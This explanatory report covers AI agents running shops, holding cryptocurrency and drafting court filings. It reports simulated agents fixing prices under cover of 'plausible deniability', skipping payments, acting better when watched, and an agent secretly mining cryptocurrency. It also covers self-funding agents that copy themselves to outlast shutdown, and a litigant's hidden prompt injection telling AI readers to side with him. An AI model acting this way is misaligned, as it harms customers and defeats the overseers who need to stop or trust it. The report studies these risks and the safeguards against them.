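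In its written reasoning early in one run, Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the run it considered proposing such an agreement to a rival because it could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it does.

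### When agents do the buying too

In these tests the customers were people or simple simulations, but in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in 2025, AI agents act for both sides, with 100 customer agents ordering from 300 business agents. The customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A buyer whose agent takes the first offer may pay too much even without any error or fraud. Some models also sent their payments to dishonest sellers after reading planted instructions, while others resisted.

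Anthropic tried something similar with real goods in Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded on behalf of Anthropic employees. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and told the seller that its user had allowed it to spend less than $5 on a gift for itself. The purchase was within the agent's authority, but the user probably didn't need the balls.

### Incompetence or misconduct

Project Vend partly supports the view that the agents were simply bad at business and that better models will fix this, but progress has been uneven. Claudius mostly stopped selling at a loss once it could see what it had paid and had to check before quoting a price, and the best simulated score doubled in less than a year. However, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as the older Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership".

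The other reading is that more capable agents bring different risks, most importantly that customers may bear the loss instead of the owner. When Claudius sold cubes below cost, its owner lost money and could see this in the accounts. But an agent that fixes prices or withholds refunds makes money for its owner at customers' expense. The accounts then show good results, so the owner has less reason to look into how the agent achieved them. In the United States, price fixing between real competitors is a crime, and a company that didn't know what its agent was doing could still face an investigation and lawsuits.

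The second reading seems right about where the danger lies, but the results don't show that misconduct simply grows with ability. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while paying its refunds and quoting real prices to suppliers. Fable 5 colluded the most in its rounds and finished behind both of its rivals. Training and instructions probably matter more than ability. Anthropic blamed much of Claudius's softness on training that made the model eager to help, and Andon Labs suspects that dishonest tactics appear when training rewards them. If so, developers can reduce these tactics, but buyers can't avoid them just by choosing the model with the best sales record.

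### From the simulation to a real shop

There are good reasons to doubt that an agent would behave as badly in a real shop. Several models recognised that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The instruction to do whatever it takes also encourages ruthlessness, and a sensible owner wouldn't write it. But many owners would write "maximise profit", and nobody had told the models to lie.

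Claudius and Luna mostly erred in the opposite direction, by giving too much away and tolerating a worker who was nearly always late. This is only weak evidence that real shops are safe from the conduct seen in the simulation, because Claudius and Luna ran on different models from those in the table and had no competing agents to collude with. People also stepped in when things went wrong.

The simulated results are therefore better evidence of what a model may do under pressure than of how often it would do it. In some cases Opus 4.8 declined to collude because it expected a penalty, and in another it went ahead after concluding that the simulation's rules didn't forbid it. An agent that reasons this way could behave well in a closely watched shop and badly in one that nobody checks. Running the same model with the same instructions in both settings would test this more directly.

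More real businesses may soon provide that evidence. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, phone and banking. It opened as a research preview with a waiting list. Owners who use it will have to arrange their own safeguards, including the guaranteed wages and human review that protected Luna's staff. Approving each purchase won't be enough, because an agent can agree to fix prices by email without buying anything. An owner could block messages to competitors, or at least have someone read them.

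## AI agents that hold cryptocurrency and buy their own services

Luna pays for Andon Market's stock with a company card, so a bank can refuse a payment and Andon Labs can cancel the card. An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can send money without a bank. Its mistakes are harder to undo, and it may be able to rent the computers it runs on, so it could keep operating after its owner loses interest or wants it to stop.

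### A key instead of a card

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose ownership appears on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. A wallet stores a private key, a long secret number that lets anyone who has it sign transfers from the corresponding address. Developers give an AI agent a wallet by connecting its language model to a tool that signs with the key. In February 2026, the large cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet". The crypto critic Molly White responded in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a joke prompt injection telling AI agents to transfer all their assets to her.

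An AI agent can pay in cryptocurrency without the bank approval that a card payment needs. The blockchain network checks only that the signature is valid and that the sending address has enough money. Once the transfer is recorded, normally nobody can reverse it, so the sender depends on the recipient to return the money. One person or AI agent can create thousands of addresses without giving a name.

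AI agents mostly pay with stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar each. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the issuers Circle and Tether can freeze their tokens and do so to enforce sanctions. An agent that holds stablecoins is therefore easier to stop than one that holds bitcoin, which has no issuer.

A standard called x402 lets an agent buy from a website without opening an account. The website responds to a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. According to Mao and colleagues, agents can buy data and computing power this way without a human authorising the payment.

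Some agents have already lost large sums. The current version of Marino and Juels's *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone about $100 and sent tokens with a market value of $450,000, though selling them all at once would probably have raised less. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 worth of the cryptocurrency ether to an attacker who had fed it commands. A bank might have blocked either payment as suspicious, and could have tried to recover the money afterwards.

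A seller can also take an agent's money and deliver nothing. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers, could replace some of the protection a card gives. But Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform, Virtuals, made over $3 million in deals with each other without escrow. Escrow also requires someone to judge whether the seller delivered, and if that judge is another AI agent, a dishonest seller can try to manipulate it.

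### A pyramid scheme that outlasts its author

Marino and Juels argue that four properties of cryptocurrency, combined with AI agents, create new ways for AI to do harm. In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically.

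One property of cryptocurrency, called sovereignty, is that no bank or government controls it. If an agent ran a pyramid scheme, the authorities might identify the scheme and still be unable to stop victims' money from reaching the agent. An agent could also raise money through ordinary trading, which looks harmless, and then spend it on a cyberattack.

Nobody can erase a past blockchain transaction or, in most cases, change a smart contract. If an AI agent writes a smart contract to run a fraudulent scheme, the victims can't get their money back, and the scheme may keep attracting new ones long after somebody has switched off the agent.

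Pseudonymity means the blockchain shows addresses instead of names. Investigators may not be able to tell who runs the agent, or even whether a person or an AI agent created the scheme. This uncertainty also makes it hard to know how common such schemes are and how much effort to put into preventing them.

Finally, smart contracts let strangers do business without trusting each other, because the contract pays automatically once someone meets its conditions. This helps honest companies that sell computing power, but also criminals who would otherwise worry about not being paid. Marino and Juels imagine the agent offering a bounty for an assassination. Someone might claim it without knowing that an AI had posted it, perhaps long after the agent had stopped running.

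Marino and Juels acknowledge that these properties do not always hold. Many exchanges check customers' identities before swapping cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and investigators can follow payments on the public record. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has rolled back transactions at least once.

They also respond to the objection that these are familiar crypto crimes, now committed by AI agents, by arguing that the agents can operate at a larger scale, make errors and pursue goals nobody gave them. The fraud itself does seem familiar, since people already run pyramid schemes through smart contracts. But fewer people need to take part when an AI agent runs the scheme, so the police have fewer suspects and perhaps none who intended a fraud.

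The proposed safeguards start before a model's release, when developers would test whether it tends to create scams or hide its payments, and whether it can learn to use cryptocurrency without a tool made for that purpose. Agents with wallets would have spending limits, and their smart contracts would have an off switch. Wallet companies and exchanges would watch for suspicious activity. Stablecoin issuers could demand evidence, such as a fingerprint scan, that a human had approved an unusual payment.

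To win the support of other cryptocurrency users, Marino and Juels would apply these restrictions only to AI agents. That may be difficult because issuers often can't tell which pseudonymous addresses belong to agents.

### Paying to keep running

Whoever operates an AI agent's servers can switch them off, even if the agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet. For this reason, Allen and colleagues list the idea that a wallet frees an agent from human control among common misconceptions. The safety concern is what the agent can buy with the money.

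*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that earns money and spends it to keep itself running without human help. The system needs a server for its program and access to an AI model. If it can rent a second server, it can copy its program and memory there, and closing the first server no longer stops it. It can pay for access to a model, so it doesn't have to steal one.

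The agent also needs accounts on other services to find customers and receive work. It could pay people to do tasks that software can't. A platform called RentaHuman already lets AI agents hire humans for jobs in the physical world, and Qu and colleagues worry that an agent might hire people to help it commit crimes.

To keep running, such an agent would need enough expected income to cover the cost of the model, servers, outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. It would also have to start new copies faster than others shut them down. Each shutdown can waste rent the agent has already paid, which raises the income it needs.

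All of this could happen even if the agent does not value survival for its own sake. A developer might release an agent as an experiment, or set one up to make money and then forget about it.

Some companies already sell what such an agent would need. According to *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026), Conway Cloud, introduced in February 2026, rents out servers and AI models for stablecoins without requiring an account or an identity check. Its companion program, the Automaton, monitors its own wallet, saves money when the balance is low and stops running when the balance reaches zero. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected that agents running without meaningful oversight were a step in the wrong direction.

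Christopher noted that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud worked at a meaningful scale. Its creator, who goes by Sigil, describes the Automaton as an agent that needs no human operator. But Sigil also reported buying more servers for Conway Cloud, so a person still owns the machines and can presumably turn them off.

Another service, Venice.ai, accepts cryptocurrency for the use of AI models and doesn't require an account, according to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026). On Spore.fun, launched in 2024, AI agents with their own wallets issue tokens to cover their costs and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reports that some have survived and others have died out. These agents run on secure hardware that hides their wallets' keys from everyone, including the person who started them. The hardware is designed to prevent that person from keeping a copy of a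 key and emptying the wallet, which the owner of an ordinary agent can do.

### How well AI models perform each step

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests whether AI models have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. It covers obtaining a model, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. The tests use simulated services where possible.

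In its first results, published in 2025, the institute measured how often a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts at a task. The best of seven models did so more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models were good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated identity check, although the institute expected newer image generators to improve their results substantially.

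In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running.

The AI Security Institute still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time, though it might be able to retry. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself outside the tests, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But these results are more than a year old and models have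 become much more capable since, so the low scores on the later steps are no longer very reassuring.

A model that can do something also won't necessarily try to do it. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model in the institute's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. However, Marino and Juels cite a case in which researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections, without being told to, to mine cryptocurrency (use computing power to earn new coins). This suggests that an agent may seek resources without being asked, but not that this agent was trying to avoid being switched off.

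### Closed accounts and thin profits

There are good reasons to doubt that many AI agents could cover their running costs from their earnings. One is that providers can close their accounts. Even a hosting company that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't ask for customers' names has an owner, an electricity supplier and an internet provider, and the authorities can put pressure on all of them.

Qu and colleagues reply that central control would make such agents rarer without eliminating them, because an agent can spread its copies across providers and countries. They add that even a few could do serious damage, as early computer viruses did. This is probably true, but making them rarer would still be worthwhile, and an agent that has to keep moving has less time and money for anything else.

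Earning a steady income is also difficult. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% to a professional standard. Newer models should do much better. But few of the crypto agents that Qu and colleagues describe support themselves through ordinary work, and most depend on issuing joke tokens. The best-known agent, Terminal of Truths, promoted one until its holdings were worth over $1 million. That money depends on speculators' enthusiasm, which may not last, and people who buy the tokens late can lose most of what they paid.

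In a more ordinary case, a developer's agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. At that price, the agent would have had about $32 left for servers and fees. A single week's earnings are also weak evidence that the agent could earn a steady income.

Costs are falling, however, and Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could survive on a single profitable niche, even one that pays only some of the time. They also warn that an agent under pressure to cover its costs may find that fraud or spam pays better than honest work. Thin profits could therefore reduce the number of self-funding agents but make those that remain more dangerous.

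For now, most agents with wallets probably have an owner who expects to profit. Qu and colleagues think developers will first build agents that share a wallet with them or pay them part of the surplus. A developer who shares the wallet can slow the agent down by withdrawing the money.

Such an owner may also be liable for what the agent does. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, the law firm Gamma Law expects courts to treat an agent's payment as the user's own if the agent acted under authority the user gave it. The firm warned that "broad instructions create broad exposure". Allen and colleagues point out that it's unclear whom the authorities could pursue once nobody directs the agent any more.

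### What limits, extra keys and identity checks would stop

An AI agent doesn't need full control of its wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients, human approval for payments above a certain amount and a way to cut off the agent in an emergency. The most important limits should be as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still apply when the agent's own software misbehaves. Some blockchain accounts can enforce these limits themselves.

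A cap of $1,000 per payment would have prevented both the $450,000 tip and AIxbt's $100,000 payment. If the token is volatile, the cap needs a reliable source for the current price, or it may allow much larger payments than the owner intended. A list of approved recipients would probably have protected AIxbt even without a cap, but an agent that tips strangers can't use such a list. Allen and colleagues also suggest a circuit breaker that suspends an agent when it spends unusually fast, which could stop a thief who takes the money in many small payments.

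Another option is a wallet that needs two of three keys to move money. The agent could hold one key and its owner another, with a spare kept in a safe. Neither a confused agent nor a thief who stole its key could make a payment alone. Marino and Juels suggest that a more trusted AI agent could provide the second signature, but the AI chief executive in Project Vend was lenient, which is a reason to have a person sign large payments instead. That person must read each request before approving it, because a bad payment can't be reversed through a chargeback.

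All these controls apply only to the wallet they are set on. An agent that can run code can create another wallet and ask its customers to pay there. A developer who wants an agent that nobody can stop has no reason to set limits. Wallet controls therefore protect well against mistakes and theft but do little to contain an agent with its own income.

Companies that sell servers can require identity checks whether or not an agent's developer wants them. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and software, lets AI agents open accounts, register web addresses and put programs online. The payment company Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and a human must accept Cloudflare's terms. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider.

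If one of these agents starts sending spam, Cloudflare can close the account and identify its owner. A provider that never asked for a name can shut down the server, but the agent can return with a new address.

Identity checks also target the step where models did worst in the first RepliBench results. An agent could still get past them with fake documents, which are getting better, or by hiring a person to pass the check. A check at sign-up also doesn't show whether the customer is still supervising the agent a year later. Providers could ask customers to confirm this regularly and suspend the servers of those who don't respond, which would catch many abandoned agents.

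The larger problem is that an agent can use a provider that doesn't check its customers' identities. Allen and colleagues explain that financial regulation has mostly applied where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on servers may never need an exchange, so those rules would not cover it unless governments also required companies that sell computing power to check identities.

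## Court filings written by AI

US federal courts usually have someone to question about a filing, because a person has to sign it and give an address, whereas an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet can leave investigators with nobody to question. The difficulty for courts is the volume of filings. A person with a chatbot can produce a professional-looking complaint in an afternoon, and the court has to deal with it even if the claim is hopeless.

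Most of the evidence concerns self-represented litigants, people who bring or defend a case without a lawyer. US courts call them "pro se".

### More lawsuits without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases. For most of that period, self-represented litigants accounted for about 11% of cases. Their share rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. They filed 41,490 cases in 2025, compared with an average of about 23,200 a year from 2005 to 2022. In 2026, they had filed another 29,323 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

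Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to start a case, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The rise was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and other cases where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened. The share barely changed in more specialised fields such as patents and securities fraud.

Self-represented cases took about as long to finish as before, but each produced more docket entries, which record motions, responses, orders and hearings. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. There were also more cases, so the number of these entries per court rose by 158%. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, so lawyers are probably using AI too.

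### Looking for AI in the text

To check whether AI was writing the complaints, Shah and Levy randomly selected 1,600 from a public archive of court documents, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026. They removed the court's standard header and ran the rest through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI generated a text. They counted a complaint as flagged if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated it.

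Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The 2026 figure rests on only 36 flagged complaints, so the true share in the archive could plausibly be between 13% and 24%.

The 18% covers complaints by lawyers as well as by self-represented people, so it is not the share of self-represented people who use AI. The sample probably includes too many complaints by lawyers, because the archive's documents come from users of a browser extension, who are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share across all complaints is higher than 18%.

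Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI detectors can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, wrongly flag people who aren't native English speakers, and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. The single false alarm among 800 older complaints is good evidence against the first problem but weaker evidence against the second, because the archive contains few complaints by people without lawyers. Any missed AI text would make the true share even higher. A flag also doesn't show how much the AI did, since someone may have written out the facts and asked a chatbot to tidy the language.

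Two other studies found substantial use of AI. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimated that AI wrote 13.9% of recent complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and some other federal cases, excluding complaints on a court's standard form. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of 2026 civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). State and local courts handle over 90% of US civil cases, so the federal figures may understate the change.

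### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy link the rise in self-represented cases to ChatGPT because the share of such cases had been stable for about two decades and then rose in nearly every state, mostly in the kinds of case where a chatbot would help most. They don't claim to have proved that ChatGPT caused the rise. Everyone gained access to it at the same time, so there is no group without it to compare against.

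Georgetown Law offers two other explanations. One is that household debt has risen, and people who fall behind on their bills get sued and can't afford lawyers. The other is that federal agencies cut back consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025, leaving individuals to sue for themselves.

Debt lawsuits and the 2025 cuts may both have contributed to the increase, but neither fits the whole pattern. Debt lawsuits would mainly add self-represented defendants, whose number fell, and the cuts came after the jump in 2024. AI therefore probably explains a good part of the increase, though nobody can yet say how much.

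The clearest example is Vermont, where self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs wanted the court to make the US immigration agency decide a delayed application. One widely shared online guide told applicants to have Microsoft Copilot draft the papers and then pay a freelance lawyer $150 to review them. AI made these lawsuits cheaper, but applicants also chose Vermont because its court was fast, and online communities showed them what to do.

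### Fifty extra filings in Minnesota

After his divorce, Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesota man, sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge in federal court. He wrote his first complaint by hand and asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he submitted a typed complaint, prepared with ChatGPT and Claude, along with 50 additional filings. One was a "Case Law Synthesis" of decisions that supposedly supported him. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling and ordered that any further filings from Sauve would be "shredded without any additional notice". This account comes from The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*.

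Sauve had already sued and lost without AI. AI then let him file far more documents, but they did not fix the problem that had made him lose.

The extra filings cost him very little, because a federal court charges $405 to open a case but nothing for each later motion. Someone at the court had to read every document, and a clerk had to caption it and enter it in the public record, as TechSpot noted.

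Opponents also have to spend time and money. A defendant can't safely ignore a complaint, and answering it may mean checking every case it cites. AI can invent a convincing citation in seconds, while a lawyer may need to search several databases to be sure the case doesn't exist. Mealey's *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration* quotes a defendant in Nevada who complained of an "inequity in effort" because the court and the other parties had to search the record for mistakes after "a few well-placed computer clicks" by the plaintiff.

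The law firm Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, found that self-represented employment lawsuits rose by 49% in 2025 (Strom, 2026: *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

Federal courts can't easily expand to keep up, because Congress sets the number of federal judges. In Colorado, a senior magistrate judge expected the federal court's civil caseload to double to 7,000 in 2026, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). Immigration detention cases account for part of that increase.

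Schiltz called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". That seems too strong on the evidence through 2025, when cases still finished as quickly as before. But the big jump in docket entries came only that year, so delays may not have shown up yet.

### Hidden instructions in Connecticut

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing a weight-loss company in a Connecticut state court without a lawyer, added instructions for any AI model that might read the filings. The instructions, in tiny white type that a person wouldn't see but software would read, were to agree with the filing and to treat an earlier ruling against Elliott as an error. This technique is called prompt injection, and a dishonest seller can also use it on a shopping agent.

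*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the documents on paper. Spader warned against concealing text, but Elliott then hid more of it, including a joke on the morning of the hearing. Elliott said the original instructions were an "audit" to find out whether the court was using AI, but Spader didn't believe this.

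On August 6, Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. He called this the "narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct", according to Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026). Elliott must now file on paper and in person, according to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026). The lawsuit continues, and Elliott may still use AI to draft documents after checking what it produces.

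Elliott objected that faint grey text could survive printing and a clerk's later scan, as 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reported. That's true, but printing does remove white text, and filing in person makes it harder to submit documents in bulk.

The hidden text in the motion had no effect on the case because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. It might not have worked even if the court did. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against Elliott, and it described the hidden text when asked about it. This was only one test of one model, so it offers little reassurance.

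Some judges already use AI to check documents, including Judge Braswell, who spoke to MIT Technology Review for *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). Shah and Levy suggest letting federal judges use AI more freely, and perhaps creating a lower court that would handle the simplest cases mostly with AI. This could help courts handle the volume of filings, but it would also give litigants a reason to tailor their filings to the AI. The experiments with shopping agents suggest that litigants wouldn't need hidden commands to mislead a model, because a false but plausible statement can also work.

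### Who answers for a filing

Under Rule 11, whoever signs a filing must make a reasonable inquiry before signing and is responsible for the filing even if AI wrote it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI-Assisted Research* (2025) warned that the rule "applies fully" to people without lawyers and that filing unchecked AI text can violate it.

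Judges have mostly responded to AI-invented citations by fining the lawyers. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. According to *Gardner v. Combs* (2025), courts have found fines of $1,000 to $6,000 appropriate for lawyers who cite invented cases. One lawyer paid $3,000 after promptly admitting the mistake and apologising.

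These amounts are small for a law firm, but a lawyer publicly found to have committed misconduct can lose clients and perhaps their licence. Even that risk doesn't always make lawyers check what they sign. In a trademark case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer "simply signed his name" to a filing with at least eight invented citations. Requiring a signature, like requiring users to tap a confirmation button, doesn't ensure that people read what they approve.

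Fines make less sense for people without lawyers. Sauve was living in his car, so he probably couldn't have paid one. New York's state judges have avoided imposing large fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

Some judges instead require extra work from the person who filed. In *Branden Driver v. Super Steel LLC* (2026), a federal court told a plaintiff to explain in writing how much he had used AI and how he would avoid breaking Rule 11 again. *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025) describes a Colorado case in which a magistrate judge recommended striking some filings that cited invented cases and requiring a detailed certification with future filings. The judge also referred the plaintiffs to a free legal clinic. These measures seem sensible for an honest mistake, because they take up the litigant's time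 without ending the case.

Courts can go further with persistent filers and require them to get permission before filing anything new, as they did long before chatbots. In another Minnesota case, a family kept bringing similar federal lawsuits after losing a custody dispute in state court. The judge restricted their filings but didn't fine them at that point, according to Midpage's *Rued v. Hudson*.

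In November 2026, a Florida appeals court banned a disbarred lawyer from filing on his own behalf in his case. He had allegedly "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*).

Such bans are among the few measures that directly limit the volume of filings, but they come late. A judge has to read enough of the filings to justify the order, and by then the opponent has already paid for a defence. An order from one court also doesn't necessarily stop the same person from filing in another. Courts that impose bans too readily could shut out someone whose next claim has merit.

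### What people without lawyers gain

AI can help people the courts have served badly. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Judge Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen "better pleadings" and more informed responses from self-represented litigants. But she also described a brief that seemed sensible until she found that it cited nonexistent cases. Spader punished Elliott but praised honest use of AI, writing that someone who can't afford a lawyer can now "put a readable document before the court".

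Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT and advice from friends and court clerks in an international custody dispute in which neither parent had a lawyer. In December 2025, Justice Sonia Sotomayor denied an emergency motion at the Supreme Court, giving him a win over his ex-wife, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026).

Wins like this remain rare. Shah and Levy found that fewer than 1% of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days were clear wins, both before and after ChatGPT's release. Judges dismissed 63% of the later cases, up from 60%, while other losses fell from 19% to 13% and settlements rose from 20% to 23%. Georgetown Law reads this as a sign that people without lawyers may be doing better. The improvement is small, and defendants may settle either because a claim is good or because settling is cheaper than fighting it.

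*The New Pro Se*, however, found that courts were more likely to dismiss the complaints it flagged as AI-written, and that these complaints were no more likely to win. Both studies can be right, because Shah and Levy compared all cases before and after ChatGPT, while *The New Pro Se* compared flagged complaints with others. One possible reason for the difference is that AI encourages people with weaker claims to sue.

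AI-written filings may also be unfair to the other side. Judges traditionally read filings from self-represented people generously because these people lack legal training. A federal judge in Connecticut suggested that AI could turn this leniency into an "unfair advantage", according to Law360's *Pro Se Party Given 'Benefit Of The Doubt' After Conn. AI Filing*. The concern is reasonable for polished writing, but self-represented people can't have a chatbot question witnesses for them at trial.

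AI filings can also harm people without lawyers. Georgetown Law points to evidence that companies use AI in state courts, particularly to collect debts, and that a few companies bring most of the predatory debt lawsuits, hoping to win by default. If AI lets them file more lawsuits, the harm will fall on the people least able to respond. Limits that apply only to self-represented plaintiffs would not address this problem.

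### When the AI agent does the filing

All this evidence is about documents that people drafted with AI. There is little evidence of AI agents submitting filings themselves, whether to courts, tax offices or patent offices. The detector studies can't provide it, because the text of a complaint doesn't show whether a person or an agent submitted it. An AI agent called Manfred reportedly registered its own company, but that is a much simpler filing than a lawsuit.

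An agent that can use a browser and a stored password could probably submit a document through a court's website. In federal court, people without lawyers may file electronically only if a court order or local rule allows it. Judges can therefore withdraw that permission, as Spader did in state court. A filing made through someone's account counts as signed if that person authorised it and their name is in the signature block.

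Suppose a tenant tells her AI agent to "sort out" a dispute with her landlord, and it uses her account to sue him. If she never authorised a lawsuit, the complaint is arguably unsigned, and the court must strike it unless she promptly signs it. But the court sees only her login and name, and the landlord may hire a lawyer before anyone discovers the mistake. If she told the agent to sue but never read the complaint, she has probably broken Rule 11, because she made no inquiry of her own.

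A confirmation step would help most just before submission. The agent could show the user the finished complaint, the name of the person they are suing and a plain warning that they are certifying the complaint's contents. A court could also require a step that the stored password can't complete, such as entering a code sent to the user's phone. The code wouldn't ensure that the user reads the complaint, but it would make it much harder for an agent to file without their knowledge.

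Other offices rely on signatures too. US taxpayers sign their returns under penalties of perjury, and a person who signs a patent filing must insert the signature personally. As with Delaware's company certificates, these rules determine who is responsible but don't physically prevent software from typing a name.

Unlike individuals, companies can't represent themselves in federal court and need a lawyer. This makes it harder for AI-run companies to file baseless lawsuits to delay regulators, because a lawyer who signs a baseless complaint risks a fine and professional discipline. The rule works only if lawyers check what they sign, and one in Pennsylvania signed a filing without reading the case law.

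## Manfred, the AI agent said to have registered its own company

ClawBank, a project that offers banking and company registration to AI agents, announced on May 1, 2026 that its own AI agent, Manfred, had formed a US company. Manfred also reportedly had an EIN, the tax number that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives a business, an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this on its own before (Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*).

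There is almost certainly a person behind Manfred's company, because US rules require a human's name for the tax number and a human's identity for the bank account. Manfred may well have filled in the forms, but it could have set up only the wallet without a person.

### The developer's account

The company is Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio, according to JBizNews. The names Manfred and Aineko come from Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando*, in which Aineko is Manfred Macx's robot cat. Conder also founded a software company in Kent, Ohio.

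Nearly everything known about the event comes from Conder. The press reports rely on ClawBank's post on X, his emailed statement and a video interview. They don't quote the IRS or name the bank. In *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, da Costa wrote only that Manfred had "purportedly" formed a business. Conder also had a commercial interest in the story, since ClawBank's X post announced that other AI agents could now form companies through ClawBank.

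The reports differ on whether a human signed anything. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) states that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times wrote that US law lets an AI agent form a company if a human co-signs the first filing. According to Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, Conder signed as the company's "legal guarantor". None of the three cites a document. An LLC doesn't normally need a guarantor, so Conder may have signed a different document, such as a bank agreement.

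JBizNews reports that Manfred claimed, in a manifesto published in April, before the Ohio registration, to have a bank account. If that account existed, it can't have belonged to Aineko LLC, which wasn't yet registered, or to Manfred, because software can't be a bank's customer. It probably belonged to Conder or to another company.

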